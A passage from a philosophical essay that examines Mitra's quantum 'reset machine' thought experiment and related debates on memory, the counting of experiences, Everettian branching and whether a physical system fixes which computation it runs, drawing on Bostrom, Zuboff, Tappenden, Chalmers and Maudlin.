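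The same is true of Mitra's machine. On his reading, machines that know of a disaster have weight 0.001 and escape with probability 0.9901, so a weight of about 0.00099 moves from danger to safety. Machines that reset at random have weight 0.0999 and end up in a disaster with probability 0.0099, so about the same weight moves from safety to danger.

So a machine deciding at the time of the backup has no reason to adopt the scheme if it cares equally about all its possible futures. Its risk stays the same, and at a typical tick it has a one in ten chance of losing its recent memories with no benefit. After it has seen the asteroid, it might well want to reset, but only if it doesn't mind passing the danger on to others. In the forum discussion, the commenter likewise noted that equally selfish healthy copies would refuse to take part, which would leave the ill ones with nobody to trade with.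 The author replied that healthy people forget things anyway, for example in their sleep, and agreed that the scheme exploits them. Mitra's machine doesn't have this problem, because its random resets are compulsory.

The fact that the totals never change doesn't refute Mitra, who says himself that both formulas "are also valid in a purely classical setting". Suppose there are a million ordinary machines on a million planets, with no quantum mechanics involved. A thousand of them learn of a disaster and reset, and another 99,900 reset at random. Of the 100,900 reset machines, a thousand are in danger, which is again a share of 0.0099. Mitra thinks the quantum case differs because the outcome of the next observation isn't settled in advance. But if memory alone fixes experience, it's hard to see why the classical case would differ. All 100,900 machines have the same memory, and nothing in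 their experience ties any of them to one planet. The argument requires a large number of machines with matching memories. Everett's theory is one way to get them, and the forum post accordingly says that any kind of multiverse is enough.

A second forum discussion, *Are you more real if you're really forgetful*, contains an example that makes the scheme look absurd. A hundred copies of you are in separate cells, and a guard tells one of them that he will be shot the next day. The prisoner asks for a memory eraser so that he could be any of the hundred, and is delighted with his 99% chance of survival, but he is shot anyway. The post's author conceded that forgetting doesn't improve outcomes across all the copies, but argued that if one person exists as all hundred at once, you aren't any specific prisoner. Another commenter added that the two sides disagree about whether there is a fact,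 independent of memory, about which prisoner you are, and that the story presupposes there is.

That reply is fair. Mitra denies that the machine that has forgotten is in the branches of weight 0.001 rather than the others. He doesn't deny that there is an asteroid in those branches, or that a machine there will meet it. The prison story appeals to a strong intuition that he is wrong, but contains no further argument.

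A more worrying example in the first discussion is an uploaded mind running on a damaged robot. It deletes itself and reboots as a blank mind that knows nothing about the world. The blank mind matches those in very many undamaged robots, so according to the scheme its prospects are excellent. But it seems much more natural to say that the original mind has died. Mitra's machine is a less extreme case because it loses only the memories formed since its last backup. But as a machine erases more, it matches more machines and less of it remains to benefit. The commenter doubted that there is an objective answer to how much a mind can delete and still survive. If that's right, there may also be no objective answer to whether the machine escapes.

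### Soltau's extension to human beings

Mitra says little about people. He suggests that the result of an old football match may "perhaps" be open again for somebody who saw it and forgot it, depending on whether the lost memory has affected their consciousness. Soltau (2009) goes much further in *Interactive Destiny*. He notes that Everett's observers act on the contents of their memory, and infers that a human observer simply is a record of observations. In his view, everything this record leaves open, including the state of the person's own body, is indeterminate for that person. If he is right, Mitra's effect should also apply to people.

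In a 2010 version of the paper, Soltau quotes Tegmark's objection that the effect is unlikely in beings with "warm, wet brains where quantum superpositions get rapidly destroyed". Mitra's argument doesn't rely on interference between branches, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Computer chips also lose their superpositions very quickly. A more important difference between brains and computers is that a computer can restore its whole memory from a backup, whereas bad news affects a person's moods, habits and other memories. Soltau accepts that people can't delete a chosen memory, because the brain stores each one in many places.

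Soltau proposes that people add memories instead. If someone vividly imagines a success again and again, they may forget that they made it up and remember it as real. He concludes that the person is then in a branch where the success happened, and that "prayer and spells should work", though only from the person's own point of view.

This doesn't follow even if memory alone fixes experience. Let s be the weight of the branches in which the success is real, and suppose the person acquires the same memory falsely in a fraction f of the remaining branches. Mitra's own reasoning then gives the probability that the memory is true:

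s / [s + (1 − s)f]

With s = 0.001 and f = 0.1, this is again 0.0099, but it is now the chance of the good outcome. Forgetting bad news looks attractive because most machines with a blank memory are safe, whereas most people who remember the good news have invented it. If the technique works in every branch, f is 1 and the probability is s, the same as if they had done nothing. The memory would be a good sign only if false memories were rarer than real successes, and the technique is meant to make them common.

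In a later version, Soltau relies on confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what one expects to be true. He describes a man who has just bought a car and reads an article that first praises the model and then calls it unreliable. A few words in the second half make him uneasy, and he stops reading before he has taken them in. Soltau infers that the man now lives mostly in worlds where the car is reliable. But unease made the man stop, and he would have been more likely to finish an article that stayed favourable. If he remembers stopping, his memory contains some evidence against the car.

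Soltau cites a 1957 report about a patient with advanced cancer who recovered quickly on a new drug called Krebiozen. He relapsed when the press reported that the drug was worthless, recovered again when his doctor injected him with water and told him it was an improved version, and died within two days of learning that the drug didn't work at all. Soltau suggests that the patient's beliefs placed him in branches where the drug was effective. But the doctor saw the recoveries too, and the patient's beliefs can't explain that. Soltau himself says that altering a memory doesn't change the physical world, so the beliefs could at most have changed which branches the patient was in. Soltau answers that the two men don't share a single world, because each person's world is a blend of all the versions that fit their own memory. But then the doctor's memory determines what the doctor sees, and the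 patient's beliefs are still irrelevant to it.

Soltau admits that his proposal is untestable, since the operation succeeds only if it leaves no evidence. The proposal gives us no reason to think that people can do what Mitra's machine is supposed to do.

### Why nobody could confirm an escape

Mitra's machine could know that it had escaped only if it knew both that it had learned of a disaster before the reset and that no disaster is coming now. But if it remembered learning of the disaster, it wouldn't match the machines that reset at random, so it would stay in the disaster branches.

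The machine might try leaving itself a note in a drawer that explains why it reset. The note is part of the environment, so it doesn't spoil the match between memories. When the machine opens the drawer, it reads about a disaster with probability 0.0099, and a disaster is coming. Otherwise it reads about a random reset, and no disaster is coming. The machine never finds a note about a disaster that then fails to arrive, because no branch contains such a note.

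A colleague who watches from outside sees the disaster happen in every branch where she sees the machine learn of it and reset. Mitra can accept this, because the colleague's memory contains the warning and the machine's does not.

*Magic by forgetting* raises the possibility of testing the method by using it on every serious problem and checking whether life gets better on average. For the machine, this would mean counting disasters over many resets that it survives. The expected number per tick is P_reset × P_dis = p, the same as for a machine that never resets.

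Mitra nevertheless thinks that a machine which learns of a disaster after a reset should believe it would have been safe if it hadn't reset. Yet a good enough engineer could in principle recover traces of the machine's old memory from its branch. Those traces show that the machine reset because of the disaster, and so that the disaster would have happened even without the reset. To defend his view, Mitra has to trace the machine's history through matching memories rather than through the physical records in its own branch.

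He also advises against testing for disasters that nobody can prevent because, he argues, detection traps us in the wrong sector. But if the risk is p before the test, it is still p afterwards when averaged over the possible results. Skipping the test may spare someone some dread, but it doesn't make them less likely to face the disaster.

The two views therefore imply different expectations for a machine that is about to reset, 1 against 0.0099. But they agree about every note, log and tally that anyone will ever read, so no experiment on reset machines can show which view is right. Anyone who finds the escape incredible has a reason to doubt either that memory alone fixes experience or that machines with the same memory share a single experience, but the thought experiment doesn't show which to give up.

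## One memory in different surroundings: one experience or several

Mitra's reset machine can escape the disaster only if two separate claims are true. Its memory must fix what its experience is like, and all the machines with that memory must share a single experience, so that there is no fact about which of them is having it. These claims are easy to confuse because "the same" is ambiguous. Two neighbours who drive "the same car" may share one car or own two cars of the same model. Philosophers call the model a type and each car a token of that type.

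Suppose a detector has measured the silver atom but the machine hasn't read the detector yet. The total state is |b⟩|E⟩ + |b⟩|E′⟩, where the memory configuration b is the same in both branches but the surroundings, E and E′, differ. If memory fixes experience, the machine has the same type of experience in both branches, but this leaves open whether there is one token of that type or two.

If experience supervenes on memory, any two machines with the same memory have the same type of experience. But if n machines have that memory, there could be n experiences of that type, or just one, however large n is. Both possibilities are compatible with supervenience, because neither requires machines with matching memories to have different types of experience.

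A stronger thesis is that every fact about experience in the universe, including how many experiences there are, depends only on which memory configurations occur somewhere. If so, a second machine with memory b would not add another experience. This thesis needs its own argument, because memory could fix what an experience is like without fixing how many there are. Similarly, the picture on a screen depends only on its pixels, but two identical screens are still two displays.

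### Bostrom's case for two experiences

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they have one. He treats the number of people as a separate question, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share one experience.

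Bostrom's ethical argument starts with someone who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so an ethics concerned only with pain and pleasure gives no reason not to make it. The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks the cosmological data suggest. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under unification nobody could cause a pain that didn't already exist.

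He also argues that unification would undermine science in such a universe. Measurements put the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. If that is right, nearly all observers who measure it get 2.7, but a few are misled and get 3.1. Our own reading of 2.7 is evidence because such readings are far more common if the temperature really is 2.7. But if identical experiences count only once, the misled observers' experiences are about as numerous as everyone else's, and our reading is no longer evidence of the temperature.

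Both arguments assume that only the number of experiences can matter morally or as evidence. Bruno (2008), a contributor to a mailing list where Bostrom's paper came up, replies that ethics still applies even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rare and others common. He admits that proving this would require solving another problem, roughly why we don't find ourselves in bizarre histories. Even without a proof, his reply shows that a defender of unification needs some measure of experiences other than their number.

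Bostrom's appeal to intuition is weaker. He writes that if unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, on entering a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. This assumes that an experience belongs only to the first brain to produce it. A defender of unification can say that both brains produce it equally, just as a second copy of a novel contains the whole story.

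### When one computer becomes two

If two computers running the same program have two experiences, at what point does the second experience appear? Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires, and splits each wire lengthwise:

1. Current flows along the wire.
2. We imagine a plane running down the middle of the wire, with no current crossing it.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
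4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the halves far apart.

Bostrom concludes that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in, because imagining a plane can't change anything and moving the halves apart only separates things that already work independently. Without the insulation, a blockage in the upper half would have sent current around it through the lower half. With it, each half would respond to its own inputs, even if the two never receive different ones.

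If someone insulates only part of the computer, a part of the experience may exist twice. Bostrom thinks a whole experience can also exist in a fractional quantity. Suppose each logic gate gives the correct output with probability 0.99, and consider only runs in which every gate does so. Now make the gates gradually less reliable. If the gates are perfectly reliable, the computer runs the program and produces the experience. If they ignore their inputs, the computer isn't really running the program, even if the outputs happen to be correct. Bostrom finds a sharp boundary between these cases implausible, and no part of the experience is affected more than any other. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly, so a system might have, say, 0.85 of an experience that feels exactly like a whole one.

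One could say instead that it is indeterminate whether the program runs. Bostrom thinks fractional quantities of experience make this vague idea precise. They also let him answer Chalmers's fading argument, because the half-silicon person's experience of red could diminish in quantity while staying just as bright, leaving no change in quality for the person to overlook.

### The case for one experience

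The only earlier defender of unification Bostrom found is Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (1990), he imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, with electrodes feeding both the same signals. A scientist instantly swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate. It seems natural to say that you stay where you were, and this still seems right as the scientist swaps the remaining quarters one by one. But after the last swap, all your original matter is at the other end of the table, just as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and exchanged them, in which case we would have said that you moved.

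Zuboff doubts that the difference in history could be enough to put you at opposite ends of the table. He concludes that one subject was having one experience in both brains all along. He suggests that an experience is like *Huckleberry Finn*, which is still one novel with one Huck when a bookshop has two copies.

Bostrom replies that each brain has its own experience at every moment of the procedure, and that it doesn't matter whether we say the brains changed places. This seems right, because the same puzzle arises if someone swaps two identical ashtrays quarter by quarter, and nobody infers that there was only ever one ashtray. Zuboff thinks the cases differ because a subject, unlike an ashtray, can't move one half at a time. But this assumes that there can't be fractions of a subject, which Bostrom disputes.

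Zuboff's other argument is statistical. If your existence depended on particular matter coming together in a particular way, it was very improbable, but if any matter would have done, it was much more likely. He compares this with finding a thousand coins all showing heads, which favours the theory that they have heads on both sides. Even if the argument works, it concerns which person you are, and one person could still have two experiences. Zuboff himself concludes that all conscious beings are the same person, although their experiences differ.

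In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017), the philosopher Paul Tappenden has a more modest aim, to show that unification is intelligible. He imagines a single observer, Hydra, whose body consists of matching organisms in many parallel universes. When she says "I see a single apparatus which weighs one kilogram", she seems to be wrong, because there are many and together they weigh far more. Tappenden answers that her apparatus is the set of all of them and has only the properties they all share. If some universes contain a duck in a closed box and others a rabbit, Hydra's box contains neither in particular. When she opens it, she splits into an observer who sees a duck and one who sees a rabbit.

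### Counting machines in different branches

Tappenden applies the same idea to Everett's theory. After a measurement but before the observer learns the result, her body has split but her mind hasn't. Soltau, in *Multisolipsism*, likewise holds that a memory record exists in many worlds at once, even though decoherence ties each body to one of them. He cites David Deutsch, who asks which of his identical copies he is and answers, "I am, of course, all of them." Deutsch reasons that every copy asks the question and any true answer must be the same for each. This shows that the copies should say the same words, but not that they share one experience.

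Bostrom's examples are ordinary brains and computers, but his test for when one computer becomes two can also be applied to branches. Once decoherence has separated the branches, an input to the machine in one branch doesn't affect the machine in the other. By his test, there are then two computers and, if duplication is true, two experiences.

It is harder to count when the branches differ only far away. Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, considers a radioactive decay near Andromeda that both has and hasn't affected a planet there. If |ψ⟩ is an observer on Earth and |χ⟩ and |χ′⟩ are the two possible surroundings, then

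|ψ⟩ (c|χ⟩ + c′|χ′⟩) = c|ψ⟩|χ⟩ + c′|ψ⟩|χ′⟩

The left side of the equation looks like one observer whose surroundings are in a superposition, and the right side looks like two observers. Saunders argues that we don't have to count only one. If amplitudes are properties of the observers and c differs from c′, the two observers aren't even exactly alike.

But the equation doesn't require us to count two experiences either. If rewriting a state could produce a second observer, rewriting the state of a single distant electron would be enough, since we can write its spin as |+⟩ or as a sum of up and down. Someone who thinks memory fixes experience can't appeal to the amplitudes, because the machine's memory doesn't store them. A defender of duplication therefore needs decoherence to pick out the real branches, and even then, as Wallace argues, their number has no definite value. Bostrom's fractions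 can't replace that number with Born weights, because they depend on how reliably the parts compute, and a chip is equally reliable in branches of weight 0.36 and 0.64.

Unification has a similar difficulty. After measuring two atoms, the machine's memory contains 00, 01, 10 or 11, so there are four experiences if each memory counts once. Their Born weights are about 0.13, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.41. If only the number of experiences mattered, the machine could learn nothing about the atoms from these records. But counting branches wouldn't give these weights either. Unification and duplication both need a reason to use Born weights instead of Bostrom's frequencies, and once they have one, his argument about the background radiation no longer favours duplication in Everett's multiverse.

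A thought experiment that Tappenden takes from the philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll shows that counting copies of an observer can give the wrong probabilities. Alice's device measures an atom that is equally likely to be up or down, and she doesn't look at the result. Bob's device then measures a second atom, but only in the branch where the first was up. After the first measurement there are two Alices, one of them in an "up" branch. After Bob's there are three, two of them in "up" branches. If each Alice divides her confidence equally among the copies, her confidence in "up" rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because of something Bob did elsewhere, even though the Born weight of "up" is still 1/2.

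Sebens and Carroll avoid this with the principle that Alice's confidence about her own part of the world shouldn't depend on what happens outside it. Tappenden worries that critics will think Sebens and Carroll designed the principle to get the answer they wanted. He argues that unification gives a deeper reason for it, since there is only one Alice until she looks, and Bob can't change how many there are. This explains why she shouldn't count copies, but Tappenden relies on Sebens and Carroll's own derivation to get unequal weights such as 0.36 and 0.64.

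### Worlds that overlap and worlds that diverge

The disagreement about how many experiences there are also affects what a machine could be uncertain about before the detector fires. Wilson (2012), in *Everettian quantum mechanics without branching time*, uses terms from the philosopher David Lewis to distinguish two pictures of Everett's worlds. Overlapping worlds share their early parts, while diverging worlds are separate throughout but exactly alike at first. Before the detector fires, a single machine belongs to both worlds if they overlap, but there are already two machines, exactly alike, if they diverge.

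Wilson writes each world as a list of properties at successive times. Two lists may agree in every entry except the last. He argues that the physics doesn't determine whether a shared entry stands for one event that belongs to both worlds or for two events of the same type.

Wilson chooses divergence because of an argument by Lewis. If I have two futures, one with a sea battle tomorrow and one without, it makes no sense to wonder whether there will be a battle, because both futures are mine. Wilson thinks this problem is especially damaging to overlap in quantum mechanics. If the worlds overlap, the machine will certainly see "up" and will certainly see "down", so neither result can have a probability below 1. If they diverge, a machine that knows the complete quantum state can still wonder which world it is in. Wilson concedes that overlap involves fewer things, but he thinks the advantages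 of divergence outweigh this.

Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Branching and Uncertainty*, tried to make room for uncertainty on either picture. They propose interpreting ordinary sentences so that speakers can't say in advance which branch is theirs. Following Lewis's treatment of people who split, they suggest that two people are present even before the branching, each with their own thoughts. According to *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019), Tappenden objected that neither person could refer to their own body, because they share one until the measurement. Saunders later proposed that "person" should mean a history together with a particular branch. He presents this as a claim about words and agrees that the mathematics can be read either way.

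Lev Vaidman, another defender of Everett's theory, thinks that a single observer splits and that only her successors are uncertain, each until she looks. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) reports the philosopher David Albert's objection that this uncertainty comes "too late in the game" to guide a decision made before the measurement. Tappenden replies that an observer can still have a reason to bet beforehand if she knows that, while waiting to look, she would regret not having bet.

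The views differ as follows about a machine that has yet to read the detector.

| View | Before the detector fires | After it fires, before the machine reads it |
|---|---|---|
| One observer splits (Vaidman) | one observer, not uncertain | two observers, each uncertain |
| People share their early parts (Saunders and Wallace) | two observers in one body, each uncertain | two observers, each uncertain |
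| Worlds diverge (Wilson) | two observers in two bodies, each uncertain | two observers, each uncertain |
| Unification (Tappenden) | one observer, not uncertain | one observer in two bodies, not uncertain |

Tappenden restores some uncertainty by adding a sound. A bell rings in one branch and a whistle blows in the other, but the observer doesn't know which sound goes with which result. Her memories now differ between the branches, so she has split, and each successor can wonder about the result. For a machine, one extra bit would be enough, provided it differed between the branches without revealing the result.

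Wilson's kind of uncertainty requires a fact about which machine is asking. If one experience spans both worlds, "Which world am I in?" has no answer until the memories differ. But someone who thinks memory fixes the type of experience can still hold that each reset machine has its own, identical experience. On that view, a machine that has just erased its knowledge of the disaster will still face it.

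### What the bits are about

The surroundings might also affect what a memory is about. Hilary Putnam argued this in 1975 with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have used the word "water" in the same way but to talk about different substances. Tyler Burge extended the argument to social surroundings. Someone who says he has arthritis in his thigh has a false belief about arthritis, because doctors use the word only for diseases of the joints. If his community had used it more widely, the same words and inner states would have expressed a different belief. The view that content can depend on surroundings in these ways is called externalism.

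Suppose a one-bit machine records whether an atom is up or down. In one branch, a technician has wired the detector in the usual way, so the machine writes 0 for "up". In another, she has swapped two wires, so it writes 0 for "down". Both machines run the same program and hold the bit 0, but the first has a record of an atom that was up, and the second has a record of one that was down.

It doesn't follow that reading the 0 would feel different to the two machines. Putnam's argument concerns what the word "water" refers to, and the liquid on Twin Earth may taste exactly like ours. Someone who thinks memory fixes experience can therefore accept externalism and say that the surroundings help determine what a state is about but not what it is like to be in it. If the branch state fixes experience, the surroundings could affect both, though Putnam's and Burge's examples give no reason to think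 the surroundings affect what the state feels like.

Externalism is harder to combine with unification, because the single experience would have to be about "up" in one branch and "down" in the other. In *Against Semantic Externalism and Zombies*, Tappenden (2016) rejects externalism because he holds that minds with different contents must be different minds. He imagines that electrons have an undiscovered structure, with five parts in our region of the universe and seven in a distant region that is otherwise the same. If we share one mind with our doubles there, our word "electron" can't mean the five-part kind for us and the seven-part kind for them, so for that mind electrons have neither structure yet. Tappenden admits that this conflicts with the intuition that water was already H₂O in 1750, before anyone had detected its composition.

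Some philosophers reject the separation between content and feeling because they think what an experience is like consists in what it represents. Combined with externalism, this view implies that swapping the wires could change the machine's experience without changing any bit in its memory. Someone who thinks memory fixes experience has to deny one of these views, or say that only content determined inside the machine affects how its experience feels. But even if the wires matter, a classical description can include them and the history of how the machine came to use its symbols, so the exact quantum state of the atoms would still make no difference.

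## Whether a physical state settles which computation is running

The case for memory assumes that the machine is running a particular program. If the same object could count as running any program, its bits would not fix its experience, because a 0 could play different roles under different programs. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this is true of nearly every physical object. Searle's example was a wall which, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor Wordstar. In 1988 Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object open to outside influences, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them).

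### A clock that runs any program

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) simplifies Putnam's proof by replacing the rock with a counter and using a toy machine that Alan Turing described. It is a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second, moving through three positions, A, B and C, unless a lever brakes it.

Now take a clock that counts from 1 to 6, and write the wheel's positions underneath.

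| Clock reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel turning freely | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Wheel with the brake on once it reaches C | A | B | C | C | C | C |

Suppose we say that the clock is in state A when it reads 1 or 4, state B when it reads 2 or 5, and state C when it reads 3 or 6. The clock then goes through ABCABC, just like the free wheel. A clock that reads 1 will reliably read 2 next, so the match isn't a coincidence. To get the run with the brake on, we only have to change the labels so that every reading from 3 onwards counts as C.

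A longer program needs more clock readings. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes the idea behind the trick as the "simple mapping account". On this account, a system implements a computation if someone can group its physical states so that they match the computation's states and transitions. If the account were right, and running the right program were enough for experience, every clock would have every experience that a program can produce in a finite number of steps.

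The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects on grounds of computational complexity. One way to develop this objection is to point out that someone who labels a million clock readings as a run of a chess program has to work out all million steps first, so the clock supplies only distinct numbers. This explains why nobody can use a clock to choose chess moves, but it doesn't obviously explain why the clock has no experience, unless experience depends on how hard it is for somebody else to find the labels.

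### What the machine would have done

Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the clock matches one run of the program without implementing the program. If someone had pulled the lever at the start, the wheel would have stayed at A. Under the first labelling, nothing anyone could do to the clock corresponds to pulling the lever. A program has a rule for every combination of state and input, and Chalmers requires each rule to hold of the machine as a law of nature does, even if the present run never uses it. On his account, a machine running a program must therefore satisfy counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances.

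Chalmers then looks for ways around his own condition. A clock with a dial (any part that stays where someone puts it) can satisfy all the counterfactuals for a program that takes no input. Dial setting 1 goes with the actual run, setting 2 with a run from another starting state, and so on until every state of the program has a label. He accepts this result and concludes that programs without input are too simple to describe a mind.

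Programs that take input are harder to map onto an arbitrary device, but labeling the device's states still works if it keeps a list of everything it has received. Each possible input history puts the device in a different state, which we can label with the state the program would have reached. By this standard, if a device always outputs 0 and has a list and a dial, it also runs a program that tests each number for primality and then outputs 0 regardless of the result. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, which leads him to a stricter condition.

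Chalmers requires each component in his account of functional organisation to have its own region of the machine and to be able to vary while the others stay the same. A system that imitated this through labels alone would have to store the previous state of every part in each part. With three parts, each part would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. So no clock, wall or rock comes close to running a complicated program. Chalmers thinks that even a system that grew like this shouldn't count as running the program, but he leaves open what extra condition would rule it out.

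### Machinery that never moves

This reply deals with the clock, but it also makes a machine's experience depend on parts that may be inactive at the time. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, objects that an experience depends entirely on the physical activity going on while it lasts. Adding an inert object that never interacts with a machine therefore can't give the machine a toothache or take one away. He argues that this principle is inconsistent with two claims that a computational theory of consciousness needs: that running a certain program on a certain input is enough for an experience, and that a system has to perform some nontrivial computation to have one.

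*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* describes the two machines in his argument, Klara and Olympia. Klara runs the supposedly conscious program and can deal with any input. Olympia goes through the same states as Klara did on one particular input, but can't do anything else. A computationalist will say that Olympia isn't really computing anything. So we place a copy of Klara next to each of Olympia's states, and arrange for a copy to take over if a different input arrives. The combined system now responds correctly to any input. But when the expected input arrives, the copies do nothing. If the copies make Olympia conscious, then machines that did nothing determined whether there was any experience. *Conscious Computations* poses the same problem for a computer made of hoses, to which someone adds spare tanks, floats and chains that never move.

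Bishop imagines a robot looking at a red square. While the square stays in place, someone deletes the unused instructions from the robot's program one at a time, such as those for green or blue squares, until the robot can only step through a fixed sequence. If counterfactuals matter to experience, the robot's experience of red must change at some point, although each deletion removes something the robot wasn't using. Bishop concludes that the experience never changes. Since a clock can match the fixed sequence, he takes this to show that functionalism is false.

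The clockwork robot no longer responds to its input, but Bishop replies that the original robot would be just as unresponsive if its camera cable broke and froze the stored image on red. Even with the cable broken, though, the rest of the original robot would react if a few bits of the stored image changed, whereas the clockwork robot wouldn't. Chalmers makes a similar point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brain would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex.

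The functionalist's best option is probably to reject Maudlin's principle. Whether a smoke alarm is working depends on what it would do if there were smoke, even when there is none. Perhaps whether a machine sees red also depends on what it would do if the square were green. But a toothache seems to be an event, like a noise, rather than a capacity, like being in working order. Chalmers admits in a footnote that the problem needs a full treatment of its own. Functionalism survives, but functionalists have to accept that jamming an idle lever could end an experience without changing anything the machine is doing.

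### Mitra's input-output table

Mitra's second paper on the subject tries to keep the counterfactuals without letting events that never happen affect experience. Mitra (2018), in *Entangled states considered as physical representations of classical algorithms*, begins with a puzzle that came out of discussions with Paul Almond. Three computers simulate the same person. In one simulation the walls of the room are white, and in the other two, which are exactly alike, they are black. It seems that the person should expect black walls with probability 2/3. Now replace one of the black-room processors with a dummy that simply copies whatever the other one does. The dummy computes nothing, so the probability should be 1/2. But the dummy goes through exactly the same operations as the processor it replaced. The two differ only in what they would have done with different input. (Someone who counts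 identical experiences as one would say 1/2 in both cases.)

Almond took the puzzle to show that the material running a program affects the probabilities. Mitra instead attributes it to classical physics. In a deterministic classical world, the physical state at an instant contains no information about the laws by which it changes, so it can't contain the machine's counterfactuals either. A processor's wiring does differ from a dummy's, but knowing what the wiring would do with another input requires the laws as well as the state.

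He thinks quantum mechanics offers a way out. He starts from the total state Σ|b⟩|E(b)⟩ and makes one assumption about consciousness, that a single definite experience is compatible with an astronomically large number of bit strings. When people recognise a face, they are aware of the pattern but not of the mass of detail their brains used to find it. If B is the set of all memory configurations compatible with a given experience, the experience corresponds to

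Σ |b⟩|E(b)⟩, with b running over B only

According to Mitra, each |E(b)⟩ contains the whole history of how the machine arrived at b, so the sum pairs each result with what led to it. One can read the sum as a table of inputs and outputs. He proposes that awareness is this correlation.

Take a machine that computes NOT, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. After one step its memory contains the output, and its surroundings contain a trace of the input, T₀ or T₁. If the machine is classical and received a 0, we find a 1 in the memory and the trace T₀. The same record would fit a machine that outputs 1 whatever it receives. In the quantum case, suppose that half the weight belongs to branches where the input was 0 and half to branches where it was 1, and that the experience is the same in both. The state is

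(|1⟩|T₀⟩ + |0⟩|T₁⟩)/√2

and contains both rows of the table for NOT. The machine that always outputs 1 would be in the state |1⟩(|T₀⟩ + |T₁⟩)/√2, in which memory and surroundings aren't entangled at all. So the quantum state does distinguish two machines that a single classical run leaves indistinguishable. Mitra contrasts this with a table on paper, which needs a caption to explain how to read it. No law of physics makes anyone read the table as the caption instructs, but the entanglement is a physical fact.

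The Born weight of each memory configuration is ⟨E(b)|E(b)⟩, the squared length of its environment state. (Mitra's paper has the square of this quantity, which must be a slip, because the silver-atom machine's weights would then be 0.13 and 0.41 instead of 0.36 and 0.64, and they wouldn't add up to 1.) The weight of an experience is the sum of ⟨E(b)|E(b)⟩ over every b in B.

On this proposal, a machine's bits may determine which experience it could be having, but they aren't enough to give it one. A machine with memory b in a world with no other branches would have a table with only one row, so it would lack the correlation that awareness requires. A single branch state isn't enough either, because the sum covers many branches. It covers fewer than the total state does, since it leaves out all the memories that go with other experiences.

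Salom's *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) also moves from the triviality problem to quantum mechanics. He argues that a brain working only by classical physics would be no better able to produce experience than someone writing out a particular long string of digits, and he thinks the most plausible conclusion is that classical physics is insufficient. But a quantum state helps only if it settles which computation is running, and Mitra's example shows that it may not.

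### Two tables in one state

The example consists of two qubits, quantum systems with two basic states each:

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Mitra reads this as the statement that the second qubit is in state |x⟩ if and only if the first is. But in terms of |+⟩ and |−⟩, the scaled sum and difference of |0⟩ and |1⟩, the same state is also

(|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2

Multiplying out the brackets gives |00⟩ + |11⟩ again, because the terms in |01⟩ and |10⟩ cancel. This is a second table, relating different properties of the two qubits. Another table uses the states |R⟩ = (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2 and |L⟩ = (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2, where i is the square root of −1. The original state equals (|RL⟩ + |LR⟩)/√2, so in this table the second qubit is always the opposite of the first. The same state therefore encodes a table for copying and a table for NOT, and the reader needs a caption to know which is meant.

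Chalmers accepts that a computer can run two programs at once, and he would expect two minds if both programs were of the right kind. This bears on whether both tables could be real, but the two programs use different causal connections in the machine, while the entangled pair's infinitely many tables all come from rewriting a single sum.

Unequal weights help to some extent. The state 0.6|00⟩ + 0.8|11⟩, rewritten in the other basis, becomes

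0.7 (|++⟩ + |−−⟩) − 0.1 (|+−⟩ + |−+⟩)

The second table now contains errors, with a total weight of 0.02. In general, if all the weights differ, exactly one choice of basis for each system gives a table without errors (this is called the Schmidt decomposition). But if the weights are 0.49 and 0.51, the errors in the |+⟩ and |−⟩ table have a total weight of only 0.0001. Real computers make errors too, so a theory that ties awareness to correlations can't reasonably require the correlations to be perfect.

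Moreover, the table without errors may be the wrong one. Let the weights be exactly equal and let the environment states |ε₀⟩ and |ε₁⟩ have a tiny overlap r, which we take to be a positive number. Then

(|0⟩|ε₀⟩ + |1⟩|ε₁⟩)/√2 = |+⟩ (|ε₀⟩ + |ε₁⟩)/2 + |−⟩ (|ε₀⟩ − |ε₁⟩)/2

On the right-hand side, the two environment states have no overlap, and the weights are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2. So the only error-free table is the one for |+⟩ and |−⟩, however small r is. Decoherence always leaves some overlap r, so a rule that picks the most exact correlation could select |+⟩ and |−⟩ instead of the machine's bits.

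A third system works better. Suppose light bounces off the register and carries away its own copy of the bit:

(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2

Only |0⟩ and |1⟩ now give a sum in which each of the three systems perfectly records the other two, even though the weights are equal. If we pick out the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ for the light, the other two systems are left in a superposition of |00⟩ and |11⟩, which is entangled unless a or b is zero. But a row of the table needs a definite state for each system. Decoherence produces many such copies in the surroundings of an ordinary computer, so there is good reason to treat the bits as the right basis there.

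But this only works if we insist on tables of that kind. Written with |+⟩ and |−⟩ throughout, the three-system state is

(|+++⟩ + |+−−⟩ + |−+−⟩ + |−−+⟩)/2
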